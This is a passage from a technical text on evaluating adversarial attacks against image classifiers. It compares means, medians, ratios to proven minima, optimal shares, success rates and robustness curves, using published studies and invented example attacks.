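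The mean and the median can rank two attacks in opposite orders even when failures are rare. On ImageNet, *Decoupling Direction and Norm* reports a median distance of 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.32 for the longest run of DDN. The means are 0.38 and 0.36, although DeepFool's mean excludes the 1.5% of images on which it failed. Dolan and Moré found a larger reversal, between the median and the third quartile, when they timed general optimization programs. They divided each program's time by that of the fastest program on the same problem. The median ratio was 1 for LOQO and 2.4 for MINOS, but the third quartile was 13.9 for LOQO and 4.3 for MINOS.

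### Two kinds of ratio, and the results of Carlini and colleagues

Distances of 0.04 in $L_\infty$ and 8 in $L_1$ are hard to compare, so studies with proven optima usually report how far an attack is from the minimum as a percentage. Carlini and colleagues measured this for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they had adapted from $L_2$, across their 90 searches for each network and norm. The fifth column below is calculated from the two means before it, and the last column is the average improvement they report.

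| Network and norm | Searches | Attack's mean | Mean minimum | Reduction in the mean | Mean reduction per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 finished | 0.042 | 0.038 | 10% | 11.6% |
| | all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 3% | 6.0% |
| Ordinary, $L_1$ | 6 finished | 1.94 | 1.731 | 11% | 34.9% |
| | all 90 | 7.551 | 7.492 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ | 81 finished | 0.211 | 0.193 | 9% | 11.6% |
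| | all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 | 7% | 10.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_1$ | 64 finished | 6.44 | 6.36 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| | all 90 | 8.187 | 8.128 | 0.7% | 4.5% |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack comes within about 12% of the minimum in $L_\infty$ and about 6% in $L_1$. They ignore the row with six finished searches, which they consider too few to support a conclusion. That row still illustrates how the two kinds of average can differ. The means, 1.94 and 1.731, differ by 11%, but the average improvement per search is 34.9%.

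Both figures can be right because they weight the searches differently. The ratio of means is itself an average of the individual ratios, with each one weighted by its minimum distance:

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i d_i^*}=\sum_i\left(\frac{d_i^*}{\sum_j d_j^*}\right)\frac{d_i}{d_i^*}$$

An input with a minimum distance of 4 counts twenty times as much in the average as one with a minimum distance of 0.2. If one search reduces the distance from 0.4 to 0.2 and another reduces it from 4 to 3.8, the mean falls from 2.2 to 2.0, or 9%. But the individual reductions are 50% and 5%, which average 27.5%.

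There is a similar pattern in the published numbers for the six searches. The searches shortened the distance by a total of $6\times0.209$, or about 1.25, and their percentage improvements add up to 209%. Dividing 1.25 by 2.09 gives 0.6, which is the average distance weighted by percentage improvement. The ordinary average is 1.94, so the large percentage improvements must have come mainly from searches with short distances.

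The invented attack B has a higher mean of ratios (2.40) than ratio of means (1.95) because its two bad results are on inputs with fairly small minima. If they were on inputs 9 and 10, the mean of ratios would be 1.43 and the ratio of means 1.75. The mean of ratios better measures how close an attack typically comes to the optimum, since each input counts equally. However, it becomes unstable when a minimum is close to zero, and it is undefined for images that the model already gets wrong. The ratio of means measures how much the attack overstates the model's average robustness.

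A percentage is also ambiguous without a stated denominator. A distance twice the minimum is 100% above it, but reducing that distance to the minimum is a 50% improvement. Carlini and colleagues do not specify which of these percentages they average.

The averages also hide a lot of variation. On the adversarially trained network, the proven $L_\infty$ minima for one image of a 9 were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's distances, depending on the target label. When the attack did badly for one label, it often did badly for the same image's other labels too, because the gradient initially led away from the closest example. The 90 searches therefore provide less evidence than 90 separate images would. Random starting steps didn't help much, but a small step toward the proven closest example was enough for gradient descent to find it.

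### Searches that the solver did not finish

The finished searches in the table are an easier sample than the full 90. The $L_\infty$ means for the ordinary network imply that the attack's distance averaged about 0.078 in the 52 unfinished searches, nearly twice the 0.042 average in the finished ones. In $L_1$, the distance averaged about 8.0 in the 84 unfinished searches, four times the average in the six that finished.

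Including the unfinished searches doesn't solve the problem, because the closest example found before the time limit has to be used in place of the unknown minimum. For the 52 unfinished $L_\infty$ searches, this gives an average improvement of about 1.9%, compared with 11.6% for the finished ones. The attack may have been closer to optimal on those inputs, or Reluplex may have run out of time before it found anything closer. The 6.0% average for all 90 searches is therefore a lower bound on the true average improvement, and the 11.6% applies only to the inputs whose searches finished.

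Selection can also distort a comparison between models. The mean $L_\infty$ minimum of the finished searches was 0.038 without adversarial training and 0.193 with it, which suggests that training made the network 5.1 times more robust, but the two means cover different searches. Carlini and colleagues instead compared the 35 searches that finished on both networks, where the mean minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of those 35, the minimum fell, by 12.8% on average, which neither mean shows.

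The heuristic attack would have given nearly the same result. On the same 35 searches, its mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Its distances were too large by a similar proportion on both networks, so the error mostly canceled. Such errors don't always cancel. On the defended networks in the first section, a weak attack overstated robustness by different amounts for different networks and reversed the ranking.

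### When the mean is the right summary

If every attack succeeds on every input, the mean distance lets us compare the attacks' average errors without knowing the true minimum distances. A heuristic attack can only overestimate the minimum distance, so its mean is the true mean plus its average error. The true mean is the same for all attacks on the same inputs, so it cancels when we subtract one attack's mean from another's. For example, if attack A's mean is 4.65 below attack B's, A's average error is also 4.65 smaller. Subtracting medians doesn't generally give the difference in error, and a mean of ratios to the minimum distances can't be computed without knowing those minima.

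The mean distance is good for estimating a model's average minimum distance, and the lower of two attacks' means is always the better estimate. The mean also equals the area under the robustness curve. However, it is a poor measure of how often an attack finds the exact minimum distance. For example, attack B could find the exact minimum on eight inputs out of ten and attack A on none, yet A could still have a much lower mean.

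### The choice of norm

None of these averages captures what its norm leaves out. $L_1$, for example, measures the total change to an image but not how that change is spread over it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much this matters by running three $L_1$ attacks with the usual limit on the total, then adding a cap on the change to any single pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, with caps of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the median size of the largest single change fell by 80%.

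Shirian and colleagues measure the spread of a change by its effective support, the square of its $L_1$ distance divided by the square of its $L_2$ distance. Of the two four-pixel changes in the first section, one has an effective support of about 2 and the other has exactly 4, the number of pixels altered. For APGD on an ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 increased the median effective support more than eightfold, while the success rate fell only from 89% to 85%. If two changes have the same $L_1$ distance and one has eight times the effective support, its $L_2$ distance is almost three times smaller. Two attacks could therefore have the same average $L_1$ distance but differ greatly in $L_2$ distance.

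A low average in one norm is also a poor guide to a model's weaknesses in another. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model can resist small changes spread over the whole image but be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels. They therefore evaluate models separately in all four norms.

### Can perceptual scores replace norms?

Researchers usually want small changes because people are less likely to notice them, but norms are a weak substitute for a measure of human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) ran a behavioral study and found that no pixel norm fits human perception. The alternatives it tested, including structural similarity (SSIM) and the internal representation of a neural network, did not fit either. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks, and half of those did so because other papers had.

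The best-known learned score is LPIPS. It passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations, with weights tuned to match people's judgments of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. The best evidence for LPIPS comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), in which LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, correlated well with how noticeable different attacks were to human participants.

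However, LPIPS relies on the same kind of network that adversarial attacks are designed to fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that changes too small for people to see often overturn the results of such metrics. An attack can also affect the score without targeting it. The German organization appliedAI attacked the network VGG-16 with PGD and then added each of the resulting changes to a different image, where it rarely caused an error. The two sets of images looked similarly distorted, but LPIPS based on VGG-16 generally gave the successful adversarial examples larger distances, so it was partly measuring the attack's effect on the network.

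When LPIPS used AlexNet, this difference almost disappeared for PGD but came back for Wasserstein attacks, which limit how much brightness moves across the image instead of limiting a norm. Comparing the two kinds of attack by LPIPS would therefore be unfair, and appliedAI concludes that human surveys are still necessary. The experiment assumes that a change is equally visible on a different image, which appliedAI acknowledges may not hold.

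More robust scores may help, such as those that *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds from networks trained to withstand attacks. But attacks can minimize any such score directly, as one version of ALMA does with LPIPS, which makes the score harder to use for ranking them. A low average might mean that the changes are hard to see, or that the attack exploits a weakness in the score. Proving a minimum LPIPS distance would also require the solver to model a second network with millions of parameters, while the networks that Carlini and colleagues could handle had about 20,000.

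Perceptual scores are more useful as an addition to norms. Shirian and colleagues use LPIPS this way in separate tests on ImageNet. At some caps, the attacks kept most of their success with lower LPIPS distances. But even a large set of scores doesn't fully describe an attack. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli measured 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 images with four norms and eight image-quality scores. They hoped to find groups of similar attacks, so that a defense would need testing against only one attack from each group. A few closely related attacks clustered, but most did not. Puccetti and colleagues advise against leaving out attacks based on such scores.

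## Counting the attacks that reach the proven optimum

Attack B finds the minimum distance on eight of the ten invented inputs, yet its mean distance is almost twice the true mean. To see how often an attack finds the minimum, we have to count. The optimal share is the fraction of inputs on which an attack's distance is within a stated tolerance $\tau$ of the proven optimum:

$$\text{optimal share}(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } d_i\le(1+\tau)\,d_i^*}{n}$$

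A failure has no distance, so it always counts as a miss. The tolerance in this formula is relative, a percentage of the minimum. With an absolute tolerance $t$, which is a fixed distance, the condition becomes $d_i\le d_i^*+t$.

No average shows how often an attack finds the minimum distance. Suppose one attack is 10% above the minimum on each of ten inputs, and another finds the minimum on nine inputs but returns twice the minimum on the tenth. For both attacks, the mean of the ratios to the minimum is 1.10. If only exact minimums count, the first attack is optimal on 0% of the inputs and the second on 90%.

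### The tolerance can pick the winner

The three invented attacks score very differently depending on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% of the minimum | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% of the minimum | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% of the minimum | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.1 units | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 units | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 unit | 10 | 8 | 6 |

B scores higher with no tolerance, but A scores higher with a tolerance of 10%. At 9.9%, A would still score 0, because its distance is exactly 10% above the minimum on every input. B's score is the same at all three tolerances because its two misses are more than 10% above the minimum.

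The ranking also depends on whether the tolerance is relative or absolute. A's excess distance grows with the minimum, while C's is always 0.5 units. A therefore leads C by 10 to 2 under a relative tolerance of 10%, but C leads by 6 to 5 under an absolute tolerance of 0.5 units.

A relative tolerance has no units, so it works the same way in every norm, but it becomes very strict when the minimum is small. If an image has an $L_\infty$ minimum of 0.004, about one gray level, a tolerance of 1% is a hundredth of a gray level, which an eight-bit image can't represent. An absolute tolerance of one gray level (1/255, or about 0.0039) avoids this problem, and Marro and Lombardi use it to compare seven attacks. However, it is looser for inputs with small minima, allowing an excess of 39% when the minimum is 0.01 but only 2% when the minimum is 0.2. The same value also doesn't suit other norms, since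 0.0039 is a tiny fraction of a typical $L_1$ distance.

The tolerance should not be finer than the precision of the proven optima. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated $L_\infty$ minima for 12 MNIST networks by testing limits of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 0.399. If the verifier rules out an adversarial example within 0.003 and finds one within 0.005, the minimum lies between the two, so an attack that returns 0.005 could be optimal or up to 67% above the minimum. The step of 0.002 is at most 10% of the minimum only if the minimum is 0.02 or more, so a 10% tolerance would be too fine for the most vulnerable inputs, whose minima are smaller.

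Plotting all of an attack's ratios to the minimum, sorted from smallest to largest, lets readers choose their own tolerance and read off the share of ratios within it.

### Inputs that the solver did not finish

The denominator $n$ can be all the inputs or only those with a proven minimum. Suppose the solver finishes inputs 1 to 6 of ten and runs out of time on the rest. With no tolerance, B is optimal on four of the six finished inputs, or 67%, although its true share across all ten is 80%. With a tolerance of 0.5 units, C counts as optimal on 100% of the finished inputs but only 60% of all ten, because it failed on the other four.

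Unfinished inputs can still provide some information. Suppose that on input 7 the solver has ruled out every distance up to 6.5, and the closest known adversarial example is at 7. The minimum is between 6.5 and 7. With a 10% tolerance, the three attacks come out as follows:

- B's distance of 7 is a certain hit, because it is within 10% of even the lowest possible minimum (6.5 × 1.1 = 7.15).
- A's distance of 7.7 is undecided. It is within 10% of 7 but not of 6.5.
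- C's failure is a certain miss.

Counting every undecided input as a miss gives a lower bound on the optimal share over all inputs, and counting them all as hits gives an upper bound. The bounds are close together when few inputs are undecided. Bosman and colleagues tried 2,301 combinations of network and image, with a one-hour limit on each verifier query. Time-outs and other errors left a gap wider than one step in only 61 of them, or 2.6%. The process took about 3.5 hours of processor time per training image. For their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, exact verification required too much computation to give dependable results.

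Leaving out the unfinished inputs probably makes attacks look better than they are, because inputs with large minima are harder for both solvers and attacks. To prove that an input has a minimum of six pixels, a verifier must rule out every change to five, so inputs with large minima are more likely to remain unfinished. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents an exact $L_0$ verifier and limits it to 30 minutes per case on most networks. The verifier solved 99.8% of cases when an attacker could change three pixels and 98.8% at four, but only 86.6% at five. The drop might have been larger if the tests at four and five pixels had included the largest network and the CIFAR-10 network.

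When Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD on MNIST images, it failed more often as the minimum distance to an adversarial example grew. They counted a success whenever PGD found an adversarial example within a fixed distance, which is easier than finding the closest one. But an attack that finds none within that distance has certainly missed the closest one too.

### Croce and Hein's 50 images

In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) compared four attacks against proven $L_2$ minima. They trained two small MNIST networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons and one with two hidden layers of 50 and 15 neurons. For the first 50 test images, they computed the minimum on each network with their own version of Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer program.

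Each pattern of on and off neurons corresponds to a region of inputs in which a solver can quickly find the nearest error. There are far too many regions to check them all, so Croce and Hein's new attack checks a random selection:

1. Start with the adversarial example that DeepFool returns, and check the region around the original image.
2. Pick random points near the closest adversarial example found so far, and near others up to 1.5 times as far from the original.
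3. For each point, work out which neurons are on, and find the nearest error in that region.
4. Keep the closest example and repeat with a smaller search radius.

With Croce and Hein's settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image, while the 65 neurons of the second network allow up to $2^{65}$ patterns. The attack is therefore heuristic and can miss the minimum even on a very simple network. On the one-pixel network from the section on proofs, the first error it finds is at 0.9, which is 0.4 from the original. It then samples points within 0.4 of 0.9, so it never reaches the region below 0.3, where the nearest error is.

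On the MNIST networks, it found the minimum for all 50 images. The table shows the mean and worst ratio of each attack's distance to the proven minimum. L-BFGS is an early attack named after the optimization method it uses.

| Attack | First network, mean | First network, worst | Second network, mean | Second network, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
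| Carlini-Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

Croce and Hein do not state a tolerance, but the worst ratio rounds to 1.0000, so every distance must have been within 0.005% of the minimum. The attack took about two seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second. The mixed-integer program took more than 1,000 seconds.

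When Croce and Hein plotted the Carlini-Wagner attack's 50 ratios on the first network in order, only about 70% were close to 1, although their mean of 1.027 suggests that the attack was nearly optimal. The other 30% were clearly higher, and a few were much higher. From the mean, we can estimate that the excess distances add up to about 134% over the 50 images, and the worst image alone accounts for 45%. If 35 images contributed almost nothing, the other 15 were about 9% above the minimum on average.

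L-BFGS had a similar split of about 70% to 30% on the second network, where it had the best mean of the three older attacks. On the first network, it had the worst mean of all. How close an attack gets to the optimum therefore depends on the network as well as the attack.

### How much 50 out of 50 proves

An attack can find the minimum on 50 images in a row and still miss it on others. If it finds the minimum on a share $p$ of all images, the chance that it does so on 50 randomly chosen images is $p^{50}$. This chance is 61% when $p$ is 99% and 8% when $p$ is 95%. It falls to 2.5% when $p$ is 92.9%, so the usual 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 93% to 100%, which includes an attack that misses one image in fifteen.

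To raise the lower end of the confidence interval to 99%, an attack would need to reach the proven optimum on all of 368 images. At 1,000 seconds per image, computing those optima one after another would take more than four days, even for a network with 50 neurons.

The interval is wider for scores near 50%. If the Carlini-Wagner attack was close to optimal on 35 of the 50 images, the interval for its true share runs from about 55% to 82%. Comparing two attacks takes fewer images than this interval suggests, because both run on the same images and only those where exactly one attack is close to optimal affect the comparison. Here there were about 15 such images, all in favor of Croce and Hein's attack. If the two attacks were equally good, the chance that all 15 would favor the same one would be 1 in 16,384. By contrast, A's lead over B with a 10% tolerance depends on only two inputs, and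 if the attacks were equally good, both inputs would favor the same one half the time.

These calculations assume that the images are a random sample. Croce and Hein used the first 50 images in the test set, which is probably close enough. But they used the same 50 on both networks, so the results are not 100 independent trials. The interval also doesn't apply to other networks.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues found in *Robustness Margin* that comparing networks takes a similar number of images. They compared networks by the largest change that 95% of inputs can withstand. They needed at least 200 images with estimated minima to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust, or about 100 if they assumed that the minima followed a log-normal distribution. With fewer than 20 images and no such assumption, their method tended to rate one of two equally robust networks as more robust.

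### An average ratio of 1.00

Even when researchers have proven minima, they may report only averages. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) attacks models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. These models have no useful gradient, but a mixed-integer program can find the minimum distance. For each dataset, the paper divides the attack's mean distance by the mean minimum distance. On HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, this ratio is 1.00 in $L_\infty$ for an ordinary model.

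The optimal share could be far below 100%, even though the two means match. Both are 0.004 only after rounding, so the exact means could differ by more than 20%. They also cover different inputs, since the attack's mean is over 500 test examples and the solver, which needed 52 minutes per example, ran on only 50. The same mismatch affects the ratio of 2.07 for MNIST. To compute an optimal share, Zhang and colleagues would have had to compare the two distances example by example on the 50 that the solver finished.

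### Large misses and steady near misses

The count doesn't measure how far an attack's distance exceeds the optimum. With no tolerance, B would still score 8 of 10 if its distance on input 3 were 3.01 or 300 instead of 30. A distance of 3.01 would be nearly optimal, while 300 would greatly overstate the model's robustness on that input.

The optimal share can also make a small, consistent error look like a total failure, as with A's score of 0. Such errors are sometimes easy to fix. DeepFool, for example, usually stops slightly past the border between two labels. Croce and Hein correct this with a binary search along the straight line back to the original image to find where the label changes. If A's excess distance came entirely from going too far in the right direction, the same correction would raise its optimal share from 0% to 100% but reduce its mean distance by only 9%.

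### Networks too large to solve

An attack's optimal share cannot be computed without proven minima, but a second attack can set an upper bound on it by finding closer adversarial examples. Croce and Hein also tested their attack on 18 larger networks, with 1,024 to 10,240 hidden neurons. On one of these, an adversarially trained MNIST network with a single hidden layer, their attack found a closer adversarial example than the Carlini-Wagner attack for 83% of 1,000 images. For 79 images, however, the Carlini-Wagner distance was more than 5% smaller than theirs, and for at least one it was less than half as large.

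Croce and Hein's attack certainly missed the minimum by more than 5% on each of those 79 images, because the minimum can't be larger than a distance another attack found. Its optimal share on this network is therefore at most about 92%. The share could be much lower, since both attacks may have missed the minimum on other images.

Croce and Hein's attack missed the optimum on some images because it stopped too soon. They ran it again on the 79 images, starting each time from the previous result, and after seven runs in total it had overtaken the Carlini-Wagner attack on 24 of them. The share of images on which an attack reaches the optimum therefore depends on its query budget. DeepFool's distances on the same images were about twice as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. Moving its examples back to the decision boundary shortened those distances by only about 2%, so most of its error must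 have come from going in the wrong direction.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, made the attack fast enough for networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. One of their tests shows that an attack that does well on a small network can do badly on a larger, defended one. The test used a convolutional MNIST network trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes and limited the attacks to $L_2$ changes of at most 2.0. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which had come within 3% of the minimum on average on the 50-neuron network, left this network with 64.4% accuracy even after 100,000 iterations. The attack of Croce and colleagues reduced accuracy to 3.2%.

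## Success rate at a fixed limit and the whole robustness curve

In the last of those tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack left the network with 64.4% accuracy at a limit of 2.0, so it caused an error on the other 35.6% of images. This figure is a success rate. Unlike the optimal share, it needs no proven minima, so researchers can compute it for a network of any size:

$$\text{success rate}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } d_i\le\varepsilon}{n}$$

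Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit. An input that the model already gets wrong has distance 0 and counts as a success at every limit. An input for which the attack finds no adversarial example never counts as a success.

### What to divide by

Cinà and colleagues compute the success rate over all inputs, as in this formula. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack. If $s$ is the rate over all inputs and $c$ is the model's ordinary accuracy, the rate over correctly classified inputs is $1-(1-s)/c$.

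The success rate over all inputs differs greatly from the rate over correctly classified inputs when a model is inaccurate. Two of the CIFAR-10 defenses that Dong and colleagues tested have accuracies of 66.3% and 94.1% on unperturbed images. If an attack lowers both to 40%, its success rate over all inputs is 60% on each model. Over correctly classified inputs, it is 40% on the first and 57% on the second. An attack that returned every image unchanged would score 33.7% on the first model over all inputs and 0% over correctly classified inputs.

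On any one model, both definitions rank attacks in the same order, because a higher $s$ always gives a higher rate under the second definition. The orders can differ when we compare models or numbers from different papers. The denominator can change even within one paper. Dong and colleagues divide by all inputs for targeted attacks and by the correctly classified ones for untargeted attacks.

### Three limits, three winners

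Which of the invented attacks is best depends on the limit. The second column below gives the number of inputs whose minimum distance is within the limit, which is the most any attack could succeed on.

| Limit | Vulnerable inputs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The success rate at a fixed limit does not show how narrowly an attack failed. At a limit of 6.5, A's distance of 6.6 on input 6 counts as a failure, just like B's distance of 30 on input 3, although raising the limit by 0.1 would give A its sixth success. The rate also does not show how much smaller a successful perturbation could have been. C succeeds on every input at 6.5 without finding the minimum on any of them. This is reasonable for a fixed-limit attack, which only needs to stay within the limit, but it makes the success rate a poor test of a minimum-norm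 attack.

B's 40% success rate at 6.5 has a more serious ambiguity. B fails on six inputs. Four of them (7 to 10) have no adversarial example within the limit, so no attack could succeed on them. The other two (3 and 5) have one that B missed. We can't tell from the success rate how many of the six inputs are robust and how many have an adversarial example that B failed to find.

### A robust model or a broken search

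A model can appear robust almost entirely because attacks fail to find its errors. A gradient attack needs gradients that point toward an error. Some defenses make the gradients useless without moving the errors further away, which is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from papers at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defense withstood attackers with full access to the model.

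Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Their gradients were missing or wrong, were random, or either shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large over a long chain of calculations. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and used the limit set in its original paper. Four of the seven defenses fell to 0% accuracy, two fell to 5% and 9%, and one kept 55%. These figures are for the defenses alone, although some of the papers combined them with adversarial training. The original papers had reported low success rates mostly because their attacks were weak.

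Comparing two success rates can sometimes reveal masking, which a single rate can't do. Athalye and colleagues list comparisons whose correct outcome is known in advance. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. Random changes should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. The success rate should also rise with the limit, because every adversarial example within 4/255 is also within 8/255. If any of these comparisons gives the opposite result, the search is probably at fault.

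Masking can also be accidental. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested image classifiers on voting data and found that APGD's results on one network did not consistently rise or fall as the limit grew. On two other networks, the gradients were zero. After training, the models were often so confident that the computer stored the probabilities of the two labels as exactly 1 and 0. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both 0, so the attack has no direction to follow.

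Searches without gradients can fail too. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studies tools that infer a small text-processing program from a few examples, such as "Ada Lovelace" becoming "Ada". An attacker alters some of the examples, up to a set limit, so that the tool infers the wrong program. The paper compares an exact search, which tries every combination from a fixed pool of replacements, with a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the most damaging single change.

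One comparison ran an exact search and a greedy search on two sets of 30 tasks. With a limit of one change, both scored 0%. With a limit of two, the exact search succeeded on all 60 tasks and the greedy search still scored 0%. The greedy score was therefore correct at the first limit and completely wrong at the second, and the score alone could not show the difference. The greedy search failed because the first change in a successful pair does no visible damage until the second is made. Trying every combination would have been easy, as there were only 153 per task in one set and 210 in the other.

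Si and Zhang conclude that "a failed greedy attack is weak evidence". Their exact search covers only the replacements in its pool, so its 0% success rate at one change doesn't prove that no other replacement would work.

### The check at unlimited distance

At a large enough limit, the correct success rate is known to be 100% even without a solver. An attack that can change an image without limit can turn it into a picture of something else, so it can fool any model that uses more than one label. Athalye and colleagues conclude that an attack with a success rate below 100% at unlimited distance needs improving.

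With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform gray one. The model gives that gray image a single label, which is wrong for every input with a different correct label. With ten equally common labels, no model can keep more than 10% accuracy at this limit, so a higher measured accuracy proves that the attack missed some adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the changes are large.

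*Keep It Real* (2025) applied this check to defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Under a 400-step PGD attack with high limits, every model except Hyperprior failed. The paper then replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise and got about the same results, so the real gradient was evidently no more useful than noise. The paper attributes Hyperprior's apparent robustness to masking.

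Passing the check is much weaker evidence. Another model in the same paper lost its accuracy at high limits, as it should, but its loss was still spiky and irregular, which the paper takes as a sign of some masking. A very large limit can make the search so easy that it succeeds even with a poor gradient.

An attack can also pass while producing poor adversarial examples. Of the invented attacks, C scores 60% at unlimited distance because it sometimes fails, but A and B both score 100%, even though two of B's distances are 30. An attack could even score 100% by replacing each image with a picture of a different object that the model recognizes. The two attacks that Brendel and colleagues ran on the same defended network could also both have scored 100%, though their median distances were 1.15 and 3.24. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends reporting distances, not success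 rates, for attacks without a limit.

### The curve and the area under it

Instead of choosing a limit, we can plot the result for all of them. The robustness curve $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the fraction of inputs still classified correctly at each limit:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=1-\text{success rate}(\varepsilon)$$

The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the limit grows. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed such curves so that robustness could be studied without choosing a single limit. The paper plots errors instead of correct answers, so its curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises. Its second version uses the model's original prediction in place of the correct label, so it always starts at zero.

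Researchers can draw the whole curve from an attack's recorded distances, but a curve drawn this way can never rise, so it can't show when an attack does worse at a higher limit, as APGD did on the voting data. To check for this, they have to run the attack separately at several limits and compare the results.

The mean distance is the area under the robustness curve. Consider one input with a distance of 4. The model classifies it correctly at every limit below 4 and wrongly from 4 onward, so the curve for this input alone is a rectangle of height 1 and width 4, with an area of 4. The full curve is the average of the curves for all the inputs, and its area is the average of their areas:

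$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_i\int_0^\infty \mathbf{1}[\varepsilon<d_i]\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_i d_i$$

$\mathbf{1}[\varepsilon<d_i]$ is 1 if the limit is below the input's distance and 0 otherwise. A's curve drops by 0.1 every 1.1 units, so the area under it is $1.1\times(1+0.9+\dots+0.1)=6.05$, which equals the mean given earlier. B's mean of 10.7 includes 4.0 from the area between the limits 10 and 30, where its curve stays at 20% although the true accuracy is zero.

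A success rate describes the robustness curve at one limit, while the mean distance gives every limit the same weight. Two attacks can have equal mean distances if one is better at small limits and the other at large ones.

C's curve never falls below 40%, so its area is infinite. To get a finite number, we have to stop at some largest limit $L$, which has the same effect as capping every distance at $L$:

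$$\int_0^L \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_i\min(d_i,L)$$

With $L=10$, the areas are 5.95 for A, 6.7 for B and 6.4 for C. With $L=30$, they are 6.05, 10.7 and 14.4, so B overtakes C. The value of $L$ where the plot ends acts like the penalty for failures, so a paper that reports an area has to state the $L$ it used.

The median distance is the limit at which the curve reaches 50%. A's curve stays at 50% from 5.5 to 6.6, so its median is the midpoint, 6.05.

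Both identities hold only if we count the inputs that the model already misclassifies as having distance 0. For an inaccurate model, this can make the median useless. ALP, an ImageNet defense in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, has an ordinary accuracy of 49.0%, so more than half of its distances are 0 and its median distance is 0 whatever the attack. If we leave out the inputs that were misclassified from the start, the mean becomes the area divided by the ordinary accuracy, and the median becomes the limit at which the curve has fallen to half its starting height.

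### How the limit reorders defenses

The curves of two models can cross, and their ranking then depends on whether the limit is below or above the crossing. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found several crossings among CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table gives the accuracy of four of these networks under PGD at three $L_\infty$ limits within the usual range.

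| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. PGD is a heuristic attack, so the true accuracies may be lower and the true curves may cross elsewhere.

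Risse and colleagues proved that for any two sets of limits with no limit in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every limit in one set and the second is more robust at every limit in the other. The two robustness curves only have to take turns dropping below each other, one between the first and second limits, the other between the second and third, and so on.

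Of the 22 papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues surveyed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single limit. When only one limit is reported, a training method can score well by pushing errors just past it, even if the method does little for the model's robustness beyond that limit. On two datasets, Risse and colleagues saw a robustness curve change slope at about the limit the network had been trained for.

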